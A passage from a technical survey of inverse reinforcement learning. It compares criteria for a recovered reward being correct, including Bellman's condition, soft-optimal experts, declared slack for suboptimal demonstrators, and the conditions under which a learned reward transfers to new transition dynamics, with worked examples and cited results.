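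Their own method, AIRL, builds the learner's action probabilities into the discriminator:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a | s)).

When the learner matches the expert, D is again 0.5, but this now requires f(s,a) = log π(a | s), so f still contains information about the expert. If the expert nearly always takes the same action in a given state, f is close to zero for that action and strongly negative for the others. Used as a reward, f is then strictly correct for the expert's usual policy. Lazzati and Metelli obtain the same reward by averaging over the feasible set for such experts. Fu and colleagues call this reward valid but "heavily entangled" with the training environment, and report cases where it only encourages the agent to mimic the expert.

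They therefore add a version that splits f into a reward on states and a shaping term. In theory, this version recovers the true reward up to a constant if the transitions are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment meets a condition on how its states connect. They report that it also recovered the true reward in small random environments with 16 states and four actions.

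These results apply to training that has fully converged, and tests of the rewards learned in practice are less encouraging. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) took rewards recovered by common methods and trained new agents on them from scratch. The new agents consistently did far worse than the expert, even in the environment the demonstrations came from. The paper's explanation is that older methods compute a best policy for each guessed reward, whereas GAIL and AIRL improve the policy only a little before changing the reward again. The final reward then only has to separate the expert from the learner at that point in training. In the run with one feature, the reward (1, 0, 0) separated the expert from the first policy, although the expert is not optimal for that reward.

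Failed retraining does not prove that a reward is incorrect, because the new agent may have planned badly. Sapora and colleagues note that potential shaping leaves the matching objective unchanged, so the objective does not favour rewards that are easy to optimise. They make retraining effective by using several reward networks together, occasionally resetting the policy and using a more stable training loss. They also speed it up by searching for a helpful shaping term.

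McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found similar failures in rewards learned from preferences instead of demonstrations, with a severity that could depend on the design of the reward model and the composition of the data. They warn that researchers can miss such failures if they test only the policy trained alongside the reward. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, show that pooling data from several experts can also introduce accidental patterns, which the learned reward then reflects. None of these groups reports testing Bellman's condition, which would be hard to do on continuous control tasks, so how often the rewards are incorrect remains unknown.

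### The reward for copying the expert

The reward mentioned earlier, which is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other, is strictly correct in every environment with the same states and actions. An agent that departs from the expert's policy once and then returns to it receives exactly 1 less, whatever the transition probabilities are.

It is also the easiest reward to plan with. Because the best action always has the highest immediate reward, a planner returns the expert's policy even if its transition model is completely wrong or it ignores the future.

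As with the centroid, one observation of the expert in each state is enough to learn it, so seven observations are enough for seven states. The half-margin theorem required 1.41 billion samples per action for a problem of that size with rewards on states only.

The same device can make any other reward correct. Adding a bonus κ for the expert's action raises that action's advantage by exactly κ in every state. On the two-state motorway, a reward of 1 for being behind a lorry and 0 for a clear road is wrong in both states, by 0.27 and 0.63. Adding a bonus of 0.64 for doing what the driver does makes this reward strictly correct, even though it still implies that the driver, who avoids lorries, likes being behind them.

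Some imitation learning methods reward the agent for copying the expert. *Random Expert Distillation* (2019) estimates which state-action pairs belong to the expert's behaviour and rewards the agent for staying among them. Ciosek (2021), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, analyses the simplest version, which gives a reward of 1 for pairs that appear in the demonstrations and 0 for all others. The expert itself would earn nearly 1 per step, because pairs missing from a long demonstration are rare. A learner that maximises this reward earns at least as much, so it agrees with the expert at nearly every step. Long stretches of agreement then bring the states it visits close to the expert's.

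For n states, Ciosek proves that the learner's distribution of states and actions is within η of the expert's, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the demonstration has at least

max(800n, 450 log(2/δ)) × τ³/η²

steps. Here τ is the number of steps the expert needs to approach its long-run pattern of visits from any start. The same condition guarantees a reward per step within η of the expert's, for any true reward between 0 and 1. With 100 states, τ = 5, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula asks for a billion steps, far more than it takes to see each state once if none is very rare. The expert must always take the same action in a given state, because a fixed reward always has an optimal policy that does not randomise.

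Like the centroid, Ciosek's reward can fail Bellman's condition in states that the demonstrations miss. It is zero for every action there, so the best action is the one that leads back most quickly to states the demonstrations cover, which may not be the expert's action. Lazzati and Metelli prove that planning with the centroid in the original environment still gives a policy that, from the starting state, is also optimal for the expert's true reward.

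When rewards may depend freely on actions, a learner can satisfy the strictest form of the criterion using only a list of the expert's actions. The true transition probabilities matter only when the rewards are restricted. If rewards depend on states alone, the expert's action can be better only because of where it leads, so the learner has to know where that is. A restriction can also exclude every useful reward, as with the driver who never changes lane. The learner cannot determine the right restriction from the expert's behaviour, so a user who reports that a reward is correct should also report the class of rewards it was chosen from.

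### The same actions or the same value?

Komanduru and Honorio define success as finding a reward that generates the expert's policy, and contrast this with Abbeel and Ng's aim of coming close to the expert's value. The two aims coincide if the learner must match the expert's value under every possible reward on states and actions, because only the expert's occupancy measure achieves this, and that measure determines how the learner acts in every state the expert reaches. Ciosek shows that the aims also agree approximately, up to a factor of two. They differ when the learner only has to match the expert's value under a smaller class of rewards, such as those built from a few features.

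Limited data can also make the learned policy differ from the expert's. In an example from *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022), the expert ends up in either of two states with equal probability, but one happens to appear slightly more often in the recordings. A learner that matches the recorded frequencies may then take a different action from the one recorded for the expert, because this brings its later state visits closer to those frequencies. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* avoids this with a method that copies the expert exactly in every state in the data and matches frequencies only elsewhere. With known transitions, a deterministic expert, n states, N demonstrations and episodes of length H, its expected loss is at most of order nH^(3/2)/N.

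Matching value suits a task whose important features are known and whose states are too numerous to observe one by one. The number of trajectories that Abbeel and Ng need is

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ),

which depends on the number of features k but not on the number of states. With 64 features, δ = 0.05 and an error of a tenth of the largest possible return, that is about 100,000 trajectories for a grid of any size. The method also suits an imperfect demonstrator.

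Matching the expert's actions is the better aim when the actions matter, as in predicting which road a driver will take, or when nobody can list the features with confidence. The single-feature mixture would predict the three-state expert's actions badly, even though on average it visits state 1 as often as the expert does.

A user who only wants to reproduce the expert's actions in the same environment needs far less data with cloning or the copying reward than with a correct reward on states. Komanduru and Honorio's stricter requirement is worth meeting if the user also wants to know which states could make the expert's actions worthwhile, or wants to plan for something the expert never demonstrated.

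## What counts as correct when the expert is not optimal?

Under Bellman's condition, an expert can take different actions in the same state only if those actions are exactly equally good. Human demonstrators make mistakes, and under this condition even one recurring mistake rules out the reward they were pursuing.

In the three-state environment, an expert whose true reward is (0, 1, 0) always takes a1, except that in state 2 it takes a2 by mistake one time in ten. This policy is optimal only if a1 and a2 tie in state 2. The only non-constant state rewards that make it optimal are (7, 2, 0) and its equivalents (multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant). The true reward is not among them, and they all give state 1 a higher reward than state 2. If the expert also slips occasionally in states 1 and 3, the actions must tie in every state, and only constant state rewards make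 the policy optimal. Letting rewards depend on actions does not help, because when an expert takes every action now and then, every penalty A must be zero. That leaves only potential shaping, under which all policies are optimal.

A standard of correctness for imperfect experts has to specify which mistakes it allows, either by modeling how they arise or by limiting how much they reduce the expert's expected return.

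### Modelling mistakes as noise

Maximum-entropy methods, which Ziebart and others brought to inverse reinforcement learning in 2008, assume that the expert acts partly at random and makes cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. In the version that Cao and colleagues analyse, the expert maximises

E[Σ γᵗ (r(s,a) − λ log π(a | s))], summed over the steps t.

On average, the added term is λ times the policy's entropy, which measures how random the policy is. Setting λ = 0 gives the ordinary problem, and as λ grows, the expert chooses more evenly among the actions.

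Let V(s) be the best achievable value of this objective from state s, and let Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′). In each state, the expert chooses probabilities that maximise the average of Q(s,a) − λ log π(a | s). At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so this quantity is the same for every action. Its common value is V(s):

Q(s,a) − λ log π(a | s) = V(s), for every state and action.

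Solving for π and using the fact that probabilities sum to 1 gives the soft Bellman equations:

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ) and V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), summed over the actions.

Substituting the definition of Q gives the reward:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′).

This is the earlier formula for the feasible set, with −λ log π(a | s) in place of the penalty A(s,a). Under Bellman's condition, the penalty for an action the expert never takes could be any non-negative number. Here the expert takes every action with positive probability, and a reward is correct only if its penalty for each action equals −λ log π(a | s).

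With λ = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and the reward (0, 1, 0), such an expert takes a2 43% of the time in states 1 and 3 but only 12% of the time in state 2, where a2 loses seven times as much value. The model cannot fit the expert at the start of this section, which makes mistakes only where they lose a lot of value.

### How much of the reward the policy determines

Cao and colleagues prove that, for any policy that takes every action with positive probability and any choice of V, the formula gives exactly one reward with that policy and value function. The policy does not constrain V. In the three-state environment, a reward on states and actions has six numbers. The policy removes three of the six degrees of freedom, and the other three correspond to the choice of V, whereas under Bellman's condition all six numbers could vary.

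The soft expert's behavior determines the reward up to potential shaping, so every reward that fits it has the same optimal policies in the ordinary sense. In the three-state example, if rewards depend only on states, the ratios of the probabilities of a1 and a2 in states 1 and 2 determine V up to a constant, and hence the reward up to a constant.

These results assume that the learner knows the policy exactly. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves finite-sample guarantees for recovering one member of the set, which it selects by least squares.

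For rewards that depend on actions, the remedy mentioned earlier is to observe two experts with the same reward but different discount factors or environments. This separates immediate rewards from the value of future states. The formula must give the same r for both experts' policies, which produces linear equations for their two value functions. If these equations determine the value functions up to constants, they also determine the reward up to a constant.

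In the three-state environment, two discount factors γ and γ′ are enough. Let v and v′ be the two value functions. The experts' choices between a1 and a2 determine γv − γ′v′ up to a constant, and the equation for a1 alone then determines v − v′ up to a constant. Subtracting γ times the second difference from the first gives (γ − γ′)v′ up to a constant, which the learner divides by γ − γ′ to recover v′. This division magnifies estimation errors by a factor of 2.5 for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and by 100 for 0.9 and 0.89. Cao and colleagues warn in general that the equations must be well conditioned for the result to be robust to errors in the data.

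If a1 and a2 always led to the same next states, no choice would depend on those states' rewards, so changing the discount factor would not help identify them. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains such failures through shaping. The reward remains ambiguous when non-trivial shaping can produce the same altered reward in each environment, because that reward then fits both policies.

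A deadline can replace the second environment. The expert's policy changes as the deadline approaches, even though its reward stays the same, and those changes help to separate present from future rewards. Cao and colleagues extend a 2021 result by Kim and others (not the Kim and colleagues discussed below) on such experts. With deterministic transitions, if the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every state within d steps, a task of d + 1 steps identifies the reward up to a constant. If the agent instead has to alternate between two groups of states, the reward is not identifiable, because a bonus for every state in one group raises the return of every policy equally and so does not change behaviour.

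### When the soft expert's favourite action is not optimal

Komanduru and Honorio criticize maximum-entropy methods, as they do Gaussian process ones, because their results may fail Bellman's condition even with the true transition probabilities. If the condition is applied strictly, this failure is almost automatic, because a soft expert takes every action with some probability and the condition then requires all actions to be equally good. A fairer test applies the condition only to the expert's most frequent action in each state.

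Suppose the expert first chooses between A and B, and neither choice pays anything immediately. A leads to a state with a single action worth 1. B leads to a state with ten actions, each worth 0.9. The task then ends, and there is no discounting. A is optimal. But the soft value of B's state is 0.9 + λ log 10, because the expert also values the randomness available there. With λ = 0.1 that is 1.13, so the expert prefers B:

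| λ | How often the expert chooses B |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79% |
| 0.05 | 58% |
| 0.02 | 6% |
| 0.01 | 0.05% |

So Komanduru and Honorio are right, even by the fairer test. The true reward makes A optimal, although the expert usually chooses B. Choosing a different V doesn't change this, because every reward that fits this expert differs from the true one only by shaping, which leaves A optimal.

The problem disappears when λ is small compared with the differences in value. Randomness adds at most λ log k per step for k actions, so with discount factor γ it can raise the value of an action by at most γλ log k/(1 − γ). If the optimal action's value exceeds that of every other action by more than this, the expert also chooses it most often. In the example, the expert chooses A more often once λ log 10 falls below 0.1, or λ below about 0.043.

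A defender of the soft model can reply that it describes its own expert correctly. At the start, Q − λ log π equals 1.154 for both A and B, so the reward passes the soft test exactly. If the expert behaves this way, requiring Bellman's condition makes the inference worse. A learner that treats B as the optimal choice wrongly concludes that B's actions are worth at least as much as A's. The soft method infers that A is better, and a planner using the reward it recovers earns 1, while the expert averages 0.92.

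The reply depends on whether the expert benefits from having ten options. If the ten actions are buttons that all do the same thing, it is odd for the expert to prefer B because of the added buttons, but the model predicts that preference.

Early maximum-entropy methods model whole trajectories, making the probability of each proportional to exp(total reward/λ) when transitions are deterministic. According to Cao and colleagues, this tacitly assumes a myopic expert, who considers only immediate rewards. That criticism is justified only when chance affects the next state or the expert discounts the future. Otherwise, the values of intermediate states cancel along a trajectory, so the trajectory model agrees with the soft Bellman equations. In the same example, both give B a probability of 10e⁹/(e¹⁰ + 10e⁹), or 79%, whereas a myopic expert would choose B half the time.

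### Declaring a limit on the loss

Kim and colleagues avoid modelling noise. Each demonstrator k comes with a declared slack ε_k, an upper limit on how far its return falls short of the best possible. A reward is acceptable if no demonstrator exceeds its limit under that reward. In the linear-programming form of the feasible set, the duality gap no longer has to be zero:

(1 − γ)μ₀ · v − r · d_k ≤ ε_k, for every demonstrator k.

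Here d_k is demonstrator k's occupancy measure. The inequalities that make v an upper bound on any policy's value are unchanged, and the entries of r are still non-negative and sum to 1. All the demonstrators share the same v, because the lowest possible v depends only on the reward. Each new demonstrator adds one inequality, so the set of acceptable rewards can shrink but not grow.

A new demonstrator shrinks the set of compatible rewards if its slack, the most it is allowed to lose relative to optimal behavior, is below α/z. Here z is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α is the share of its time that the new demonstrator spends on other pairs. The earlier demonstrators are all optimal for a reward of 1/z on every pair they visited and zero elsewhere, but the new one loses α/z under it. With 100 visited pairs and a fifth of the new demonstrator's time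 spent on other pairs, its slack has to be below 0.002. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The set shrinks exactly when the new demonstrator loses more than its slack under some reward still in the set.

Kim and colleagues want the accepted rewards to make a truly optimal policy optimal, although nobody has demonstrated that policy. They measure failure by the policy's largest suboptimality gap under any accepted reward. They also assume that the declared limits do not exclude the rewards the learner should keep, such as the true one.

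Their first recovery theorem says that this largest gap is at most

‖d − d*‖₁ + ε,

where d* is the optimal policy's occupancy measure, d is any mixture of the demonstrators' measures, and ε is the same mixture of their slacks. The mixture loses at most ε under an accepted reward, and replacing d by d* changes the return by at most the distance between them. (Since both measures sum to 1 and no reward exceeds 1, half the distance would do.) The bound is useful only if some mixture of demonstrators is close to optimal.

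The second theorem uses a coverage condition instead of a closeness condition. A reward is wrong if the optimal policy falls more than δ short of the best return under it. If the optimal policy still beats demonstrator k by at least ε_k − δ under that reward, the demonstrator falls more than ε_k short of the best return, so its constraint excludes the reward. If every wrong reward is excluded this way by at least one demonstrator, the largest gap is at most δ. The theorem states this condition by pairing each wrong reward with a correct reward r′. The demonstrator's loss under r′ must be between ε_k − δ and ε_k, and the optimal policy must beat the demonstrator by more under the wrong reward than under r′.

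This condition is harder to meet than it looks, because it requires the optimal policy to outperform at least one demonstrator under every reward whose gap exceeds δ. If a reward is given only for an action that the optimal policy never takes, that policy earns nothing and cannot outperform any demonstrator. The theorem therefore applies only if δ is at least the greatest frequency with which any policy can take such an action.

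Coverage alone cannot bring the largest gap to zero. A mixture of one part wrong reward and nine parts constant reward ranks policies in the same order as the wrong reward, but every gap is a tenth as large. No gap exceeds 1 on this scale, so the mixture is accepted if every demonstrator has a slack of at least 0.1. As long as all the slacks are positive, some accepted rewards fail Bellman's condition for the optimal policy.

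The method therefore depends on how it selects a reward from the set. Kim and colleagues choose the reward that maximises the difference in average return between the demonstrators and a baseline policy known to be poor, which disfavours constant and nearly constant rewards. A known difference in performance between two demonstrators can serve as a further linear constraint. The method can also require a minimum penalty for actions that no demonstrator takes.

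### Likelihood, rankings and slack compared

Kim and colleagues construct cases in which the slack constraints nearly or exactly recover the right preferences while two established methods fail.

The first case has one state and two actions, of which a1 is better. One demonstrator takes a1 99% of the time and has a slack of 0.01, while the others always take a2 and have a slack of 1. A maximum-entropy learner picks the single reward that makes all the observed actions most likely. With λ = 1 for every demonstrator, three bad demonstrators are enough to make it return 0 for a1 and 1 for a2. The good demonstrator's slack constraint, by contrast, prevents a2's reward from exceeding a1's by more than about 0.01. The general proof allows noise levels to differ between demonstrators, as long as the learner fixes them beforehand, because enough bad demonstrators outweigh any fixed setting. But a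 slack of 1 makes the method ignore a demonstrator. A maximum-entropy learner could do the same by treating that demonstrator as completely random, which the proof excludes.

The second case concerns methods that learn from rankings. There are three actions, and a1 is best. One demonstrator always takes a1, two take a2 99% of the time and a1 otherwise, and one always takes a3. The learner receives only the comparisons ranking each of the first three above the last. Two of these comparisons favour a2 and one favours a1, so the most likely reward is 1 for a2 and 0 for the others. The slack method is given the information that the first demonstrator is optimal. If the ranking method also receives comparisons ranking this demonstrator above the two that mostly take a2, it returns the correct reward, 1 for a1 and 0 for the others. The error in this example therefore comes more from incomplete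 comparisons than from a weakness of rankings.

The experiments test the slack method against a maximum-entropy baseline. The first uses a grid of 20 by 20 cells with 20 portals, and demonstrators who don't know a portal ignore it. In one series, demonstrator k knows the first k portals, so the last demonstrator is optimal. In the other, each knows a single portal. Every demonstrator provides 100 trajectories of 40 steps and has a slack of 0.1. The figures are the optimal policy's average suboptimality gap under the recovered reward, over 20 random maps:

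| Demonstrators | Slack method, 1 demonstrator | Slack method, 20 demonstrators | Maximum entropy, 1 demonstrator | Maximum entropy, 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| increasingly skilled | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| one portal each | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Episodes start in a random cell, so a gap of zero would mean that Bellman's condition holds for the optimal policy in every cell. The slack method's gap is close to zero, even when no demonstrator knows more than one portal. The coverage theorem cannot guarantee a gap this small, and the choice of reward within the set probably explains much of this result.

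In the second experiment, a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learns to score answers to arithmetic questions. A correct answer is a chain of up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knows one tool and writes "unknown" in place of the others. The test is whether the trained model scores a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool. The slack method succeeds in 63.7% of cases with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five, while the maximum-entropy baseline averages 32.3%. But the slack method also receives an answer in which every tool is "unknown", and learns to score the demonstrations above it. This extra answer identifies the demonstrators' mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show how much the slack constraints contribute.

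### One optimal expert among several

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, assume that one expert is optimal and the others are not. They show that the sub-optimal experts can considerably shrink the feasible set.

For example, suppose the usual three-state expert is optimal and a second expert takes a2 in states 1 and 3. The rewards (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) are both strictly correct for the first expert, and many algorithms prefer (0, 0, −1) for its wider margin. Starting from state 1, the second expert loses 0.22 in total under (0, 1, 0) and 1.08 under (0, 0, −1). If it is known to lose at most 0.5 when the highest and lowest rewards differ by 1, this bound excludes (0, 0, −1), whose margin is too wide. The scale has to be fixed because otherwise (0, 0, −0.4) would pass, even though it represents the same preferences as (0, 0,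 −1).

The optimal expert has zero slack, so every reward that remains is correct for it, at least from the starting state. The other experts only help the learner choose among correct rewards. If someone sets their slack limits too low, the true reward may be ruled out, but any reward that remains is still correct.

### When the assumed noise or slack is wrong

| Approach | What the learner must know about the experts |
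|---|---|
| Soft optimality | they make mistakes in the proportions the model predicts, with a known λ |
| Declared slack | an upper limit on each one's loss, on a fixed reward scale |
| One optimal expert | which expert is optimal, and limits on the others' losses |

With a single soft expert, a wrong λ does little harm. The formula multiplies log π by λ, so doubling λ doubles the reward, apart from shaping, and leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Assuming the wrong kind of noise is more serious. In the earlier choice between A and B, B becomes optimal if each of its ten actions is worth 1.1. Suppose the expert chooses B nine times in ten, slips to A at random otherwise, and uses B's ten actions equally often. Under the soft model, an expert would choose B ten times in eleven even if each of B's actions were worth only as much as A. This expert chooses B slightly less often than that,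 so whatever the value of λ, the recovered reward values B's actions below A and makes A optimal, although the expert knew that B was better and usually chose it.

For the expert from the start of this section, a badly chosen slack excludes the true reward or accepts a wrong one. The expert begins in state 1 and takes a2 in state 2 one time in ten. Scaled by 1 − γ, its loss is 0.006 under its true reward, (0, 1, 0), and 0.013 under the wrong reward, (1, 0, 0). On that scale, a slack of 0.01 accepts the true reward and excludes the wrong one, while 0.005 excludes both and 0.02 accepts both. Even a slack of 0.01 accepts a weaker version of the wrong reward, (1, 0.5, 0.5), because the loss under it is only 0.0066.

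When the slacks are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with large values and gradually lowering them while monitoring performance on validation data and constraint violations. The constraints alone are not enough to detect a slack that is too small. A constant reward satisfies them even at zero slack, so the set of feasible rewards never becomes empty, even if it no longer contains the true reward.

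## Does a reward stay correct when the transition probabilities change?

Bellman's condition tests a reward in one environment. But people often recover a reward, instead of copying the expert's policy, to use it in another. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track for a car that will have to drive on city streets.

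A reward transfers to a new environment if planning with it there gives a policy that also does well under the true reward. The transfer loss is

V*(s) − V^π(s),

where π is the optimal policy for the recovered reward in the new environment and V* is the best achievable value there. Both values use the true reward and the new transition probabilities.

A reward can stay correct when the transition probabilities change even if the expert's old policy is no longer optimal. Under the true reward, a different policy may become optimal, and the user then wants that policy. The copying reward makes the old policy optimal whatever the transitions are, so it transfers badly whenever the expert would have changed its behaviour.

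### One changed row

In the three-state example, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) are both strictly correct for an expert that always takes a1. Now suppose that a2 in state 1 leads to the three states with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 instead of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The comparison vector for state 1 becomes (0.233, −0.167, −0.067), and the other two stay the same. The reward (0, 1, 0) now scores −0.167 in state 1, so the old policy is no longer optimal for it. The reward (0, 0, −1) scores 0.067, so the old policy is still optimal. With γ = 0.9, the values from state 1 are:

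| True reward | Always a1 | a2 in state 1, a1 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| (0, 0, −1) | −3.00 | −3.20 |

A learner that plans with the wrong one of these two rewards loses 0.50 or 0.20, depending on which reward is correct. It cannot tell which is correct from the original demonstrations, because an expert with either reward would have produced them.

Without further data, the choice depends on how the learner treats the ambiguity. Of the two policies in the table, taking a2 in state 1 has the smaller worst-case loss and is also better under the average of the two rewards. But Lazzati and Metelli average over a bounded subset of the feasible set, and the resulting centroid rewards copying the expert, so a learner that optimizes it takes a1.

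A demonstration in the new environment can narrow the range of possible rewards. If the reward is fixed at 0 in state 3 and 1 in state 2, which settles the additive constant and the scale, the original expert's behaviour is consistent with any reward between −0.25 and 3.5 in state 1. If an expert with the same reward takes a2 in state 1 of the new environment and a1 elsewhere, the upper limit falls to 0.71. This excludes the reward (0, 0, −1), which becomes (1, 1, 0) when 1 is added to each state's reward.

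### Which ambiguities are harmless

Positive scaling preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Potential shaping does too if the reward can depend on the next state as well as on the state and action, because the added terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) then cancel under any transition probabilities. These terms contain γ, so the new environment must have the same discount factor.

The trouble starts when a learner expresses the shaping as a reward on states and actions only. It then has to replace Φ(s′) by its average under the old transition probabilities. In the new environment this average is wrong, which adds

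γ Σ (P_old(s′ | s,a) − P_new(s′ | s,a)) Φ(s′)

to the reward for taking a in s. Fu and colleagues make the same point with deterministic transitions.

Suppose the true reward is (0, 0, −1) and the learner recovers it with a potential of −1 on state 2 and 0 elsewhere, folded in this way. The recovered reward is strictly correct in the old environment, but in the new one it gives a2 in state 1 an unintended bonus of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The expert's action was better by only 0.06, so the planner switches to a2.

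Rewards that depend on the landing state allow a worse ambiguity, as in the earlier example of slippery and firm ground. The rewards for different landing states can change while their average stays the same, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls S′-redistribution. For example, suppose we add −1.5 to the reward for landing in state 1 after a2 in state 1, and 1 to the reward for landing in state 2. These additions average to zero under the old probabilities but 0.35 under the new ones. Multiplying both additions by the same number keeps the old average at zero and can make the new average any value.

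In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and colleagues prove a general result about two environments. Wherever their transition probabilities differ, for any average reward chosen in the second environment, some reward function has that average and is still indistinguishable from the true one in the first. They conclude that data with this ambiguity cannot guarantee transfer. The result doesn't apply to rewards that depend only on the state and action, because these can't be redistributed among next states.

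### Restricting the reward to states

Fu and colleagues recommend learning a reward that depends only on the state, which cannot contain folded shaping. They prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state, this method recovers it up to a constant, so the learned reward stays correct under any transition probabilities. The proof assumes a soft expert and requires all states to be linked. Two states are linked if some state can reach both in one step, or if a chain of such pairs connects them.

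The proof works for deterministic transitions but not for random ones. For example, if both actions lead to each of three states with probability 1/3, all the states are linked, but the expert's policy is the same for every state reward. A second theorem, that a reward must depend only on the state to transfer to all transition probabilities, is also too strong. A reward with a shaping term that depends on the next state is a counterexample.

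*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition that covers random transitions. Let D be the matrix formed by subtracting each other action's transition table from that of action a1 and stacking the differences. A single soft expert determines a state reward up to a constant exactly when D has rank n − 1, where n is the number of states. The original three-state environment meets this condition, so a soft expert's behaviour there distinguishes (0, 1, 0) from (0, 0, −1), although a Bellman-optimal expert's does not.

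Fu and colleagues tested transfer on two simulated tasks. In a maze, they moved the wall to block the demonstrated route. Only agents trained with their method and a reward that depended on the state alone consistently reached the goal. Agents trained on rewards that also depended on actions went back along the old route. In the other task, they trained a four-legged "ant" to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. An agent trained on the recovered state reward learned to turn and crawl, and scored 130 on average over five runs. That was well above the −59 scored by the policy copied from the intact ant, but less than half the 316 reached by training on the true reward.

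### Experts in several environments

If the true reward depends on the action, restricting the learner to state rewards excludes it. The alternative, mentioned earlier, is to observe soft experts with the same reward in different environments. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends to continuous states and actions the result that one such expert leaves only potential shaping undetermined, apart from the rewards of situations that its trajectories never include. The learner can therefore add

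v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) v(s′)

to the reward for any numbers v(s). With two experts, an addition goes undetected only if it has this form in both environments:

v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s,a) v₁(s′) = v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s,a) v₂(s′), for every state s and action a.

Constant v₁ and v₂ can always satisfy these equations. Rolland and colleagues write the nk equations, for n states and k actions, as a matrix with 2n columns. The two experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2n − 1, which means that the constants are the only solution. Cao and colleagues had stated an equivalent condition in a form that was hard to check.

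The original and changed three-state environments fail this test. Action a1 is the same in both, which forces v₁ = v₂, and the only row that differs then gives a single equation:

0.1 v(1) − 0.2 v(2) + 0.1 v(3) = 0.

Besides the constants, v = (0, 1, 2) satisfies the condition, so the rank is 4 instead of 5. To remove this ambiguity, the environments would also have to differ in another row, and that difference would have to impose a condition that (0, 1, 2) does not satisfy.

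Even so, the remaining ambiguity is harmless in some environments. Suppose that in a third environment, a2 in state 1 leads to the three states with probabilities 0.15, 0.4 and 0.45, halfway between the two versions. Shaping by (0, 1, 2) then has the same form there, so every reward that fits both experts has the same optimal policies in the third environment. With probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the shaping does not have the same form. Rolland and colleagues turn this into a second rank test. Rewards recovered from two environments generalise to a third if and only if observing a soft expert in the third would not narrow down the reward further.

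This weaker requirement matters because the full one is sometimes impossible to meet. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to determine the reward if the state includes a variable that evolves independently of everything else, such as the weather. A farmer who likes rain and one who hates it may behave identically on every farm. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the farmer can't influence the weather.

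In one experiment, wind pushed an agent around a grid with 400 states. Observing four experts under different wind distributions was enough to plan optimally under new ones, although it did not determine the reward. In a model of a firm's investment, also with 400 states, two experts gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 required for full identification, but the reward still transferred to a much more volatile economy. When Rolland and colleagues restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment), the two experts determined it exactly.

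These tests use the true transition probabilities, and a tiny error in them can change a matrix's rank, so Rolland and colleagues give a version that works with estimates. Suppose every estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one in spectral norm, and there are k actions. The test matrix built from the true probabilities then passes whenever the second-smallest singular value of the one built from the estimates exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor. With five actions, ε = 0.01 and a larger discount factor of 0.9, that threshold is 0.028.

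### Environments that are almost too similar

The rank tests also assume that the learner knows the experts' policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how much this assumption matters, using an example with a good state of reward 1 and a bad state of reward 0. In the first expert's environment, every action leads to the bad state with probability 0.75. In the second expert's environment, this probability is 0.25 for every action except one in the bad state, for which it is 0.25 + q.

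For any positive q, the two environments pass the rank test. But if q is small, the experts have little influence over where they go, so the reversed reward, −1 in the good state, fits their behaviour almost perfectly. In a third environment, an agent in the good state can choose whether to stay. With γ = 0.9 and a weight of 1 on randomness, a soft agent with the true reward stays 66% of the time, and one with the reversed reward stays 36%.

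Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank test with an angle. In each of the two environments, the undetectable additions to the reward form an n-dimensional plane, and the two planes always share the line of constant rewards. The second principal angle θ between the planes measures how close they come to sharing another line, whereas the rank test shows only whether θ is positive.

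Their bound follows in three steps. Suppose that each expert's policy is within ε̂ of the best return under the recovered reward.

1. An error in the reward, apart from shaping, costs an expert at least σ/2 times the error's squared length. The recovered reward is therefore within √(2ε̂/σ) of the true one in each environment, up to that environment's shaping.
2. If two planes meet at an angle θ, a point within some distance of both is within that distance divided by sin(θ/2) of their intersection. This bounds the error up to a constant.
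3. In any new environment, an error costs at most 1/(2η) times its squared length.

Together these give a transfer loss, in every environment, of at most

ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2)).

Here σ measures how clearly a change in the reward shows in the experts' behaviour, and η measures how strongly the preference for randomness limits changes in a policy. Returns include the bonus for randomness and are scaled by 1 − γ. The experts must take every action with positive probability, and every policy must visit every state with at least some minimum frequency.

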